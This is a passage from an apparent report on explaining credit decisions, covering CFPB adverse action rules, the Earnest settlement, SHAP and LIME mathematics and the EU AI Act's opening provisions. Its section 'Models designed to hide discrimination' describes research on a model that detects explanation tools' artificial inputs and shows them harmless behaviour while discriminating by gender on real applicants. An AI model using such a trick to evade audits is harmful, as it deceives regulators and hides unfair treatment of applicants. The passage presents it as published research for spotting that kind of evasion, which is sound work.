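The case for waivers depends on complex models sometimes being much better than interpretable ones. OSFI and the Global Risk Institute, whom Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, caution that complex models do not always predict more accurately. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, first circulated in 2021, the economists Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess work out when greater accuracy is worth the loss of transparency.

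In one theoretical model, a lender builds an algorithm to predict default, and a regulator with somewhat different aims oversees it. The regulator can learn only a limited amount about a complex algorithm. She can restrict the lender to algorithms simple enough for her to see completely, or permit complex ones and choose which of their properties to regulate.

A simple algorithm misses real patterns in the data, while a complex one lets the lender serve its own interests in ways the regulator doesn't check. The economists show that restricting lenders to simple algorithms is inefficient if the lender's and regulator's aims are close enough and complex algorithms perform sufficiently better. If complex algorithms perform no better, the regulator loses nothing by requiring transparency.

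The economists' other main result is that regulation based on standard explanation tools, which describe an algorithm's average behaviour, is generally inefficient. They recommend checking the specific places where the lender's interests differ from the regulator's.

For example, suppose a lender earns high fees on borrowers with short credit histories and then sells their loans to investors, so it gains by understating their risk. It has 10,000 borrowers, of whom 200 have short histories. Its network forecasts 500 defaults in total, including 6 in the small group. In fact 512 people default, 18 of them in that group. If defaults are independent, the ranges that chance would produce about 95% of the time are roughly

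$$\text{all borrowers: }500\pm43\qquad\text{short histories: }6\pm5$$

The overall result looks fine, but the result for borrowers with short histories is far outside its expected range. A scorecard built to match the network as closely as possible wouldn't reveal the problem, because 200 borrowers have little influence on the average fit. Even a perfect imitation would only reproduce the network's forecasts, including the ones that are too low. The regulator finds the fault by comparing forecasts with defaults in the group where she has reason to distrust the lender.

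The economists tested their argument on consumer-lending data. Complex models regulated with tools suited to the context served both the lender's and the regulator's aims better than simple, fully transparent models did.

This is good evidence against a blanket rule that lenders must use simple models for consumer credit, where defaults are numerous and regulators know from experience which groups to check. It is weaker evidence against such a rule for uses where nobody knows what to check. In the mortgage example, neither the bank nor its supervisor had thought about falling house prices. The bank was not hiding the risk, and a regulator choosing a targeted test would have had no reason to test for it.

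## Reasons for credit denials

A US lender must explain its decision to applicants it rejects, even if bank supervisors are satisfied with its credit model. Congress added this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1976, and it also covers lenders that aren't banks. Regulation B, which implements the Act, specifies what counts as a reason. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the regulation and its official commentary.

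### What the notice must contain

Lenders must give an adverse action notice when they refuse an application, close an account, worsen its terms or refuse to raise a credit limit. The CFPB rule, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, generally requires the notice to be in writing. If the notice doesn't include reasons, the applicant has 60 days to ask for them, and the lender then has 30 days to answer. A business with more than $1 million in annual revenue gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may notify applicants orally.

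A lender must give the specific, principal reasons for a denial. The applicant described earlier scored 55 points when the lender required 60. The lender can't just tell her that her score was too low or that she fell short of its internal standards, because the regulation treats both explanations as insufficient. It has to name factors, such as debt and length of residence.

The regulation sets no number of reasons, but the CFPB advises in its commentary that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must come from factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The commentary's example is "age of automobile", which a lender must disclose even if the applicant can't see what a car's age has to do with repaying a loan. If an applicant passes the scorecard and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from the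 officer's review, even if the officer looked at the same factors.

The duty is much narrower than a review of conceptual soundness, because the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. The lender must know that the car's age lowered the score, but doesn't need a theory of why owners of older cars default more often. A scorecard can satisfy the notice rule even if its factors were found by searching the data without any theory, as long as the lender knows how many points the applicant lost on each factor.

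Under a second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a lender that uses a score based on a consumer report in refusing credit must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. These factors explain the score, which may be only one part of the decision. If a lender combines the score with the applicant's income and refuses mainly because of the income, the ECOA reason is income, while the FCRA factors might be high card balances and a late payment. Under the CFPB's commentary, disclosing the key factors therefore does not satisfy the ECOA duty. The FCRA's notice rules also apply to employers, landlords and insurers who use consumer reports.

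### Two lawful ways to pick the reasons

Even with a scorecard, the lender has to decide what it means for a factor to have counted against someone. Most applicants lose some points on every factor. The commentary offers two methods, both of which compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average:

$$\text{shortfall on a factor}=\text{average points}-\text{applicant's points}$$

Both methods compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average, taken either among applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark or among all applicants. The factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average become the reasons for the denial.

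Suppose a lender's scorecard gives points for four factors: payment history, utilisation (the share of available credit already in use), length of credit history and recent inquiries. The pass mark is 120. An applicant gets 105 points, so the lender denies credit.

| Factor | Applicant | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 58 | −2 | 85 | 25 |
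| Utilisation | 20 | 32 | 12 | 38 | 18 |
| Length of history | 15 | 22 | 7 | 24 | 9 |
| Inquiries | 10 | 12 | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| Total | 105 | 124 | 19 | 161 | 56 |

A comparison with borderline applicants gives utilisation as the main reason for her denial, followed by length of history and inquiries. It leaves out payment history because hers is slightly better than that of applicants who were barely approved. A comparison with all applicants puts payment history first and utilisation second. The rankings differ because applicants near the pass mark also tend to have poor payment records.

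Both letters would be accurate and lawful, but they would suggest different steps to her. She needs 15 more points. If she reads the letter based on borderline applicants and pays down her cards to match their average utilisation, she would reach 117, just short of approval, and would also have to wait for her credit history to lengthen. If she reads the letter based on all applicants, she would work on her payment record instead. Matching the general average there would bring her to 130 points and get her the loan, but could take years of paying on time.

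The rule does not require the lender to tell her which comparison it made. The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either method. Because the two methods can produce different results for the most important reason, lenders have a lot of discretion over which reasons they report.

Both methods require each factor to have its own points. The small credit network described earlier does not assign points to factors, so a lender using it has to estimate each input's contribution after the fact, often with Shapley values, which divide one output among the inputs. The legal question is whether such an estimate can "accurately describe" what the model did, as the commentary requires.

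### The CFPB's position on opaque models

In a 2020 blog post, CFPB staff emphasised the rules' flexibility, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook: a lender may disclose a factor even if its link to creditworthiness is unclear, and need not keep to any particular list of reasons. This helps a lender that can't say why an input mattered, but only if it knows which inputs did.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022) allowed no exemption for complex algorithms. A lender may not use one if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons for denying credit, and its failure to understand its own methods is no defence. According to a footnote, explanations computed after the fact only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to validate their accuracy, which "may not be possible" with less interpretable models.

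A lender can validate a reason by changing the factor and running the model again. On the scorecard above, raising the applicant's utilisation points from 20 to 32 adds exactly 12 to her total, whatever else is in her file. With a network, the lender could replace her utilisation with that of a typical borderline applicant. If her score barely moved, the lender would have good grounds to doubt that utilisation was a principal reason. The circular did not describe this or any other test. Lawyers complained in the JD Supra article *CFPB issues new circular on application of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* that the circular contained nothing new about the law and no guidance to help lenders comply.

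The CFPB provides lenders with sample forms that list common reasons for denial, such as an insufficient number of credit references. In a second circular, 2023-03, issued in September 2023, the CFPB (2024) warned lenders that they could not tick the closest item on the list if it was not the real reason. For example, if an algorithm refused someone credit because of her profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably be unlawful, even if the lender believed that profession mattered because it affects future income. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped would probably have to name the type of business or the goods he bought, since "purchasing history" would be too vague.

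Skadden's *CFPB Applies Adverse Action Notification Requirement* (2024) notes that none of the reasons on the sample forms is as specific as a business's location, and the law firm concludes that the CFPB was asking for more than its own forms required. The CFPB answered that detail matters more when the data are unfamiliar. An applicant who reads "late payments" can guess what happened, but she is unlikely to suspect that her choice of shops affected her credit.

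### What examiners found in 2025

CFPB teams that included data scientists also examined lenders. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) reports that some car lenders used machine-learning models with more than a thousand input variables. These lenders had not done enough to ensure that their notices complied with the law, including in how they selected the reasons listed, and had not checked whether their selection methods gave accurate results.

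The examiners told the lenders to test and validate those methods. The report mentions no order to stop using the models. By the time of publication, the lenders had changed their procedures and sent in validation reports, which the examiners were still reviewing. The CFPB keeps the lenders anonymous and uses the plural even where a finding concerns only one, so the report can't show how common the problem was. The examiners established that the lenders didn't know whether their reasons were right, but the report doesn't give the number of applicants who received a wrong one.

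The notice rules suit models in which a few factors determine most of the score. When a model uses a thousand variables, even correct reasons may explain very little. Suppose an applicant scores 100 points below the average, with the shortfall spread over hundreds of variables, and the four largest lower her score by 3 points each. A letter listing those four reasons explains only 12 of the 100 points. The lender could cover more of the shortfall by combining 50 variables about her card spending into a single reason, but "purchasing history" is the sort of label that the CFPB called too vague in 2023.

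### The withdrawal of the circulars

On 12 May 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other guidance documents. It gave three reasons in the Federal Register (2025). It wanted to issue guidance only when necessary and when doing so would reduce compliance burdens. It was cutting back its own enforcement, partly because other federal and state agencies did overlapping work. It also saw no strong reliance on the old documents, since guidance is generally non-binding. The CFPB added that the withdrawals were "not necessarily final", but Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both circulars as withdrawn in April 2026.

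The statute, the notice rule and the official commentary remain in place. In 2026 the CFPB amended other parts of Regulation B and removed the effects test for unintentional discrimination. The effective date is 21 July, according to NASCUS's *CFPB Rule Summaries*.

The withdrawal changed the law less than it may seem, because the circulars were statements of policy that imposed no requirements of their own. The 2022 circular's main conclusion follows from the regulation, which requires specific reasons for every adverse action and has no exception for complicated models. The instruction to validate explanations computed after the fact has less legal support, because it came from a footnote and the regulation doesn't mention validation. Still, a lender that has never checked its explanations would find it hard to show that they are accurate.

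The practical change is probably larger. Applicants can't rerun the lender's model to check the stated reasons, so wrong reasons are discovered mainly when an official demands the lender's records. After the withdrawal, more of that work fell to other agencies and the states.

### Massachusetts and Earnest

On 10 July 2025, two months after the withdrawal, Massachusetts announced a settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company. The payment covered allegations of discrimination as well as inaccurate notices, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025). The state used its own consumer protection law, arguing that a breach of the federal notice rule also breached state law.

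The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the text of the settlement, describes the alleged faults in the notices. When employees refused an applicant, they picked one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked some of the educational factors that Earnest's models used, such as the rank of the applicant's school, the type of degree and the average default rate among the school's former students. If the real reason wasn't on the menu, the employee chose another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically. When it sometimes failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the credit model had refused the applicant, without any insight into how that model made its decisions.

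Only the last of these failures came from opacity. At least one of Earnest's credit models began as a scorecard whose factors and weights people had chosen, and anyone with access to the points could have worked out the true reasons for a denial. As with JPMorgan's spreadsheet, understanding the model's design was not enough, because a letter could still give false reasons if the menu omitted the true ones.

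Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them. But the company agreed to adopt methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for credit decisions, and to make it possible to validate every reason on every notice. It must also keep each application's inputs and the model's prediction. The requirement to use interpretable models is stricter than Regulation B, which lets a lender use any model for which it can give accurate reasons. However, the settlement doesn't define "interpretable", and it binds only Earnest.

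### Does the duty limit which models lenders use?

In principle, the duty to give reasons for credit denials affects how lenders and their suppliers build models. When the 2022 circular came out, the consultancy FedFin (2022) forecast that traditional underwriting and credit scores might regain market share, possibly at some cost to inclusion and efficiency. The best evidence of an effect in practice is the Equifax network mentioned earlier, which its designers constrained so that lenders could give logical reasons for a refusal. Earnest's promise to use interpretable models is further evidence, though it came from a negotiated settlement.

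The 2025 examinations are evidence that the rule does not strictly limit the use of complex models. Although the rule was nearly fifty years old, the car lenders had put models with more than a thousand variables into use without validating the reasons they sent to applicants. When the examiners objected, the lenders kept working on the explanations. A lender can buy or build software that generates reasons for a complex model's decisions. The letters look the same whether those reasons are right or wrong, so someone has to test the software to find out.

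Examinations and settlements concern models that lenders used, so they don't show how many models lenders gave up because they couldn't explain them. The duty to give reasons may have kept some very opaque models out of consumer lending. But it clearly did not confine lenders to scorecards, and its effect seems to depend heavily on whether anyone checks the reasons.

### Do the notices help borrowers?

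Congress expected the notices to discourage discrimination, teach applicants how to improve their credit and let them correct mistakes. It also hoped for more competition between lenders.

The case for correcting mistakes is the most straightforward. An applicant who has never missed a payment and receives a letter citing "delinquent credit obligations" knows something is wrong with her file. She doesn't need to know how the model works, but the letter has to give the true reason. Earnest's alleged substitutions would have defeated this purpose, since an applicant with an error in her school record might have received a letter that cited a different reason.

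The letters are less useful as advice. The applicant with 105 points may learn that utilisation counted against her, but the lender doesn't have to tell her that she lost 12 points for it, that she needed 15 more, or what level of card debt would have been low enough. She may also be unable to change the factor, as with the default rate of a school she has already attended. In October 2020 the CFPB held an online event at which teams from the financial industry designed better notices. Consumer Compliance Outlook reports that some teams wanted to tell applicants how to improve their chances next time, while others proposed chatbots, customised videos and links to helpful resources. These ideas suggest that people who knew the standard notice thought it gave applicants too little help, but they aren't evidence that a better notice would change what applicants do.

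The notice makes a lender state a reason that someone could challenge, but a single letter can't reveal a pattern of discrimination. An applicant whose letter cites her credit history can't tell whether the model refuses Black applicants more often than white applicants who are about as likely to repay. In the same round of examinations, the CFPB found disparities of this kind at credit card lenders by analysing approvals and prices statistically. For most of the scoring models they reviewed, the examiners also found possible alternatives that appeared able to reduce the disparities meaningfully with comparable accuracy. They could do this because they had the lenders' data and the means to build other models, and a refused applicant has neither.

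None of this measures whether people who receive reasons later get credit more often or on better terms. The 1976 Senate report predicted a "pervasive and valuable educational benefit", and the CFPB repeated the educational aim in both circulars without giving figures. A lender could test the prediction by randomly sending refused applicants either the standard letter or one that also states how far they fell short on each factor. It could then compare the two groups' card balances, late payments and loan applications over the next two years.

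## Feature attributions as legal explanations

A lender that uses boosted trees or a neural network has no scorecard points to explain a refusal, so it usually uses feature attributions instead. A feature attribution is a number that measures how much one input contributed to a particular output, relative to a baseline. The baseline is the reference case or population the lender compares the applicant with.

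The two best-known methods are SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Both need only to feed inputs to a model and record its outputs, so they work on any model, including one whose vendor keeps the code secret. In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, SHAP was among the explanation methods financial firms used most, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues.

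### How SHAP divides up a score

SHAP uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the gap between the applicant's output and the baseline output. The share of input *k* is

$$\phi_k=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{k\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{k\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

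*N* is the set of all *n* inputs. *S* is any group of inputs without *k*, possibly empty, and |*S*| is its size. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the others are missing. The square bracket is the change in output when *k* joins *S*. If the inputs arrive one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of *S* arrive before *k*, so the sum is the average change that *k* makes over all orders of arrival.

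A credit model usually can't run with inputs missing, so someone has to decide what to put in their place. While working at Wells Fargo, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) proposed Baseline Shapley for credit denials in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. This method fills the gaps with the values of one approved reference applicant. Another option is to draw the missing values at random from the population, but this can create impossible records, such as a card balance of $9,000 on a $10,000 limit with utilisation of 20%.

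A third option is to draw the missing values from people who resemble the applicant on the known inputs. This makes the records realistic. However, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites work showing that this version of SHAP can give a large value to an input the model ignores. The ignored input gets credit because it is correlated with one the model uses.

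A lender can avoid some impossible records by replacing related inputs together. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) treats balance, limit and utilisation as a single block for this reason. It also notes that a block's Shapley value generally differs from the sum of its members' separate values. A lender that adds up ordinary SHAP values to get a value for "card debt" may therefore rank its reasons wrongly.

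The exact calculation needs an output for every possible group of inputs, which is 64 outputs for six inputs, about a million for 20, and a number with 302 digits for 1,000. Software usually samples the groups or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

### How LIME fits a local approximation

LIME approximates the model around one applicant with a weighted sum of the inputs. As Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) describe in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, the software makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, for example by adding random noise to each value, and runs the model on all of them. It then looks for the linear function *g* that minimises

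$$\sum_{x'}\pi_x(x')\,\bigl[f(x')-g(x')\bigr]^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here *f*(*x′*) is the model's output for the altered record *x′*, and *g*(*x′*) is the approximation's output. The weight π*ₓ*(*x′*) is larger for records closer to the applicant *x*, so errors on records like hers count more. The last term, Ω(*g*), penalizes complexity, such as the number of inputs *g* uses. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation.

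A LIME number is a slope near the applicant, while a SHAP number is a share of the gap between her and a baseline that may be far from her. Nair and colleagues write that LIME won't work for credit denials when refused and approved applicants are so far apart that a linear function fits poorly between them.

### Scorecards, where the legal method carries over

For an additive scorecard, SHAP gives the same answer as the official commentary on the credit rule. Suppose the total score is a sum of points, one term for each factor:

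$$f(x)=g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)+\dots+g_n(x_n)$$

When factor *k* joins a group, only its own term changes, from the baseline group's average points to the applicant's points. The change is the same whichever factors are already in the group, and the weights in Shapley's formula sum to one. So

$$\phi_k=g_k(x_k)-\bar g_k$$

where the last term is the baseline group's average points on factor *k*. This is the commentary's shortfall with the sign reversed. For the applicant with 105 points, a baseline of borderline applicants gives −12 for utilisation and +2 for payment history. A baseline of all applicants gives −18 and −25. The two methods that the CFPB describes are thus one Shapley calculation with two baselines.

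The match depends on SHAP drawing the missing values without regard to the applicant's known ones. If SHAP instead draws them from people similar to her, her high use of available credit also lowers her expected points for payment history, and SHAP no longer keeps the factors' gaps separate.

### Two flaws that are worse together

The trouble starts when factors interact. Suppose a model puts an applicant's risk at 0 if she has neither of two flaws, at 10 if she has either one alone, and at 60 if she has both. She has both, and the baseline applicant has neither. The first flaw adds 10 if it arrives first and 50 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is

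$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(10-0)+\tfrac12(60-10)=30$$

The second flaw also gets 30, and the two values correctly add up to 60. But if she fixes either flaw, her risk falls by 50, from 60 to 10. If the lender accepts anyone whose risk is below 20, she would then get the loan. Someone who subtracted 30 from 60 would expect a risk of 30 and wrongly conclude that she would still be refused.

LIME's result depends on how it weights the records. If all four combinations of flaws have equal weight, each slope is again 30. If the record with neither flaw, which is the furthest from the applicant's, has almost no weight, each slope approaches 50. Dividing her total risk fairly between the flaws gives 30. If she wants to know what to do next, she needs the effect of fixing one flaw, which is 50.

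Interactions between factors can also determine which reasons a lender puts in its letter. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example using log-odds, the scale on which credit models commonly add up risk. A short credit history and high utilisation add 4, but only when they occur together. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. The Shapley method gives 2 each to history and utilisation, so a letter with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If that figure was a reporting error, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

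Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone is also flawed. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two problems is present, and both are. Fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so both score zero, although together they cause the whole penalty. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice are a reason not to use the Shapley ranking in some cases, but that those purposes don't supply a rule to replace it.

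A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the decision, so it doesn't need to divide responsibility among them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of telling someone that the bank would have approved her mortgage if her average debt had been 15% lower. For the applicant with two flaws, the explanation is that fixing either one would be enough.

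But the smallest change that would win approval isn't always the principal reason for a refusal. Suppose an applicant loses 40 points on payment history and 3 on inquiries, and misses the pass mark by 2. She could qualify by improving her inquiries alone, yet payment history is the principal reason she was refused. Nair and colleagues add some practical difficulties: the boundary between approval and refusal is an estimate, the nearest point on it differs from one applicant to the next, and people can change some inputs more easily than others.

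### How the baseline changes the reason

With the model and the method fixed, the lender still has to choose a baseline. Sudjianto, who was also on the Wells Fargo team, and Burakov measured the effect of this choice. They simulated credit-bureau records from a known risk formula and trained a boosted-tree model on them. In each of five runs, they calculated Shapley values for 400 refused applicants, comparing each with 50 people who had narrowly passed.

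Comparing each refused applicant with the most similar applicants who narrowly passed, instead of a random sample of them, changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Keeping the comparison group the same but replacing the trained model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7%. In this simulation, the choice of comparison group affected the leading reason far more than the model's errors did.

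One applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of her card limit. The randomly chosen group also used 53% of their limits on average but had fewer overdue accounts, so delinquency was by far the leading reason. Everyone in the similar group had been overdue on an account, and they used only 27% of their limits on average, so card debt became the leading reason.

| Contribution to her log-odds of default | Random narrow passes | Similar narrow passes |
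|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Card debt | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Age of credit file | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| All other factors | −0.44 | 0.01 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large, but the legal question it raises applies more widely. Using the random group is close to the commentary's first method. Using the similar group is a variation, acceptable only if its results are "substantially similar" to those of an official method. It is hard to argue that they are if about a third of the leading reasons change, although the two official methods can also disagree with each other.

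The applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet file age counted against her in the first comparison. The simulated formula treats young files as less risky when utilisation is high, so the attribution was faithful to what the model computed. But a lender may write "length of credit history" without saying which way it counted, and she would naturally assume that hers was too short. A monotonicity constraint on file age would have prevented the model from treating an older file as riskier.

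Shanklin and colleagues argue for a baseline close to the pass mark, because the notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving her. The Wells Fargo method allows such a baseline, but the bank's researchers illustrated the method with a much stronger profile, set at a favourable 75th percentile on every input.

### Disagreement between methods

The explanation also depends on the choice of method. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work, and 21 of them had often seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

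The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets, including one of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 inputs each. On that dataset, the methods disagreed more than on a dataset of criminal defendants with seven inputs each, and they disagreed at least as much about neural networks as about logistic regression, a simple additive model. In a classifier of news articles, where each word is an input, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. These results suggest that disagreement could be a serious problem for credit models with a thousand variables.

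Two methods can rank inputs differently and both be correct, as when one reports a slope and the other a share of a gap. But a lender has to send one letter, so it must choose between them. When Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to a second group of researchers and engineers, in 86% of the responses participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to choose. A lender facing the same choice could pick whichever method gives the least awkward reasons.

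Reasons may also change when the lender retrains its model. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), a study of credit card defaults in Taiwan, compared SHAP rankings across models. The strongest and weakest predictors tended to keep their ranks, but some others varied a lot. The study cautions against relying on an unstable variable in notices, even if it ranks near the top.

That goes further than US law, which requires the notice to describe the model that made the decision. If two models rely on different factors, different reasons are correct. Instability is more worrying when the reasons change for the same model, applicant and baseline, which can happen if the software samples too few groups of inputs.

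### An impossibility result

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that better software can't fix some of these problems. Their theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the numbers add up to the gap between the applicant's output and the baseline average. Linearity means that if a model has no interactions between inputs, each input's number depends only on its own term. The standard version of SHAP that they analyse has both properties.

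Suppose someone looks at an input's attribution and tries to tell whether raising that input slightly would raise or lower the output. Let *p* be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models in which the output rises, and *q* the lowest over all models in which it falls. If the models can be flexible enough, as neural networks can, then

$$p+q\le1$$

A coin toss scores one half on each, which also adds up to one. Across all possible models, the attribution is therefore not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

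A model with one input shows why. The input's Shapley value is the output for the applicant minus the average output for the baseline population. Suppose the risk is 20 at the applicant's utilisation of 50% and rises at higher utilisation, while the average risk is 10. The attribution is +10. If the model then changes only for people with utilisation above 80%, and the average rises to 30, the attribution falls to −10, although the model's output at and around the applicant's utilisation is the same as before.

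The result describes a worst case and doesn't apply to linear models. It also matters much less if the lender has constrained the model to be monotonic, since the direction of each constrained input's effect is then known in advance. But experiments on ordinary networks fit the theory. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approvals, and used attributions to guess the direction of an input's effect and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP did about as well as random guessing in almost all cases. LIME and simple slopes did much better on some of the tabular data, but the researchers found no way to know beforehand when they would work.

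They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times. For a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would be enough to check ten inputs for sensitivity to small changes, with no false alarms and over a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. A lender can run the model that many times because it owns or rents it.

Grouping inputs may also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs can fail even on very simple functions when the inputs are correlated, and that attributions to groups can succeed on such functions.

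### Models designed to hide discrimination

So far the lender has been honest. Slack and colleagues showed what a dishonest one could do. Both SHAP and LIME test a model on artificial records, and these often look different from real ones. The researchers trained a detector to tell the two apart, and then built a model with two parts:

$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x)&\text{if the record looks real}\\ \psi(x)&\text{if it looks artificial}\end{cases}$$

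The first part, *f*, discriminates, and the second, ψ, uses only harmless inputs. On the German loan data, *f* based its decisions only on gender, while ψ used loan payments as a percentage of income. LIME ranked the harmless input as most important for 91% of the applicants in the test set. A version designed to fool SHAP kept gender from ranking first for 85% of them, but it reproduced the original discriminatory decisions only 80% of the time.

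This trick takes deliberate effort, and the researchers don't report finding a lender that had used it. It also leaves evidence, because the model still treats real men and women differently. An examiner who compares approval rates for real applicants would see the gap, whatever the explanations show. The CFPB's examiners looked for disparities among card lenders this way.

### FinRegLab's tests of commercial tools

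The most relevant test for lenders used real US credit data and explanation tools that they can buy. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, ran the test with Blattner and Spiess, two of the economists who wrote *Unpacking the Black Box*. The results appear in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023). Seven technology companies applied their tools to the same underwriting models, which ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs, and the research team added some open-source tools. The data were a representative sample of US consumers from 2009 to 2017.

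The study tested whether the tools identified inputs that really related to a decision, whether different tools identified the same ones, and whether the information helped with a practical task, such as showing a refused applicant how to improve her chances. Some tools found relevant information for credit notices, discrimination testing and bank model-risk management, but none was best at everything.

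This is more encouraging than the near-random results of Bilodeau and colleagues, partly because finding an input that influenced a decision is easier than predicting what a small change to that input would do. Finding such an input is also closer to what the notice rule requires. But the results are mixed, so a lender still has to test even a reputable tool on its own model.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

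The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. As Slack and colleagues summarise her argument, explanations computed afterwards may not be faithful to the model, and they present correlations instead of the original computation. If an explanation matched the model in every case, the lender could use it instead of the model. With a scorecard, the reasons come straight from the calculation, so there is no separate explanation that could be wrong.

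The main reply is that complex models are often more accurate. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the European Banking Authority on this trade-off, and the theory of Blattner, Nelson and Spiess implies that requiring simple models is wasteful when the accuracy gain is large enough. Blattner and Spiess add that more accurate models could extend credit to people who are likely to repay but whom current models miss. Those people would be better off approved by an opaque model than refused by a transparent one. Rudin disputes that the accuracy gap is usually large for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as credit files.

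Analysts may need more time to build a good interpretable model, but the lender saves the expense of validating explanations for an opaque model.

However, interpretability doesn't guarantee a single correct number for each flaw. The model with two flaws has no such numbers, even though it has only three possible outputs and anyone can understand it completely. Nair and colleagues find the same problem in a linear model with just two inputs and one interaction. With a transparent model, the lender can at least see the interaction and could report it, for instance by naming short history and high utilisation as a combined reason. The commentary doesn't mention combined reasons.

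### Which duties attributions can meet

For an additive model, an attribution can fully meet the US duty to select principal reasons, because it reproduces a method that the commentary accepts. For other models, it probably can in many cases, if the lender uses a baseline near the pass mark, groups related inputs before the calculation, and reruns the model to check the factors it names. The duty is hardest to meet when inputs interact strongly, because a Shapley ranking can put a decisive factor third and the lender may not leave out a principal reason.

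Feature attributions don't meet the law's educational aim because they don't tell an applicant what would change the result. Counterfactuals fit that aim much better, but Regulation B doesn't require lenders to provide them. The EU's highest court has accepted a similar kind of explanation under data protection law.

An attribution also can't show that a lender isn't discriminating. Gender may be missing from the attribution because someone altered the model to hide its use, or because the model relies on other inputs correlated with gender. Testing for discrimination requires outcome data on groups of real applicants.

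In a bank's conceptual soundness review, attributions can help a validator notice that a model relies on a strange pattern, such as a link between old credit files and higher risk. The validator still needs other evidence to decide whether the pattern is real. SHAP and LIME use only the model's inputs and outputs, so they don't identify the circuits inside a network that produced the pattern or show whether it will hold in the next recession.

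## Transparency and human oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The main test in the EU's AI Act requires the provider of certain systems to show, before selling them, that the deployer's staff will be able to interpret the outputs and supervise the system. In the US, by contrast, a lender explains its own refusal after making it.

The Act sorts systems by use, not by how they work, so a scorecard and a neural network that rank the same job applicants face the same duties. It bans a few practices, such as generating intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies that offer chatbots must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, and separate rules cover general-purpose models.

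### How a CV-screening model becomes high-risk

Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. It may be a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a toy, that needs outside assessment under existing EU law, or its provider may intend it for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring or insurance pricing. Systems listed in Annex III are not high-risk if they pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence a decision.

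Suppose a vendor sells a neural network that reads CVs and gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100. Employers invite those who score 70 or more. Annex III lists CV screening, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, but the vendor might still hope to use the exception because a recruiter makes the final choice.

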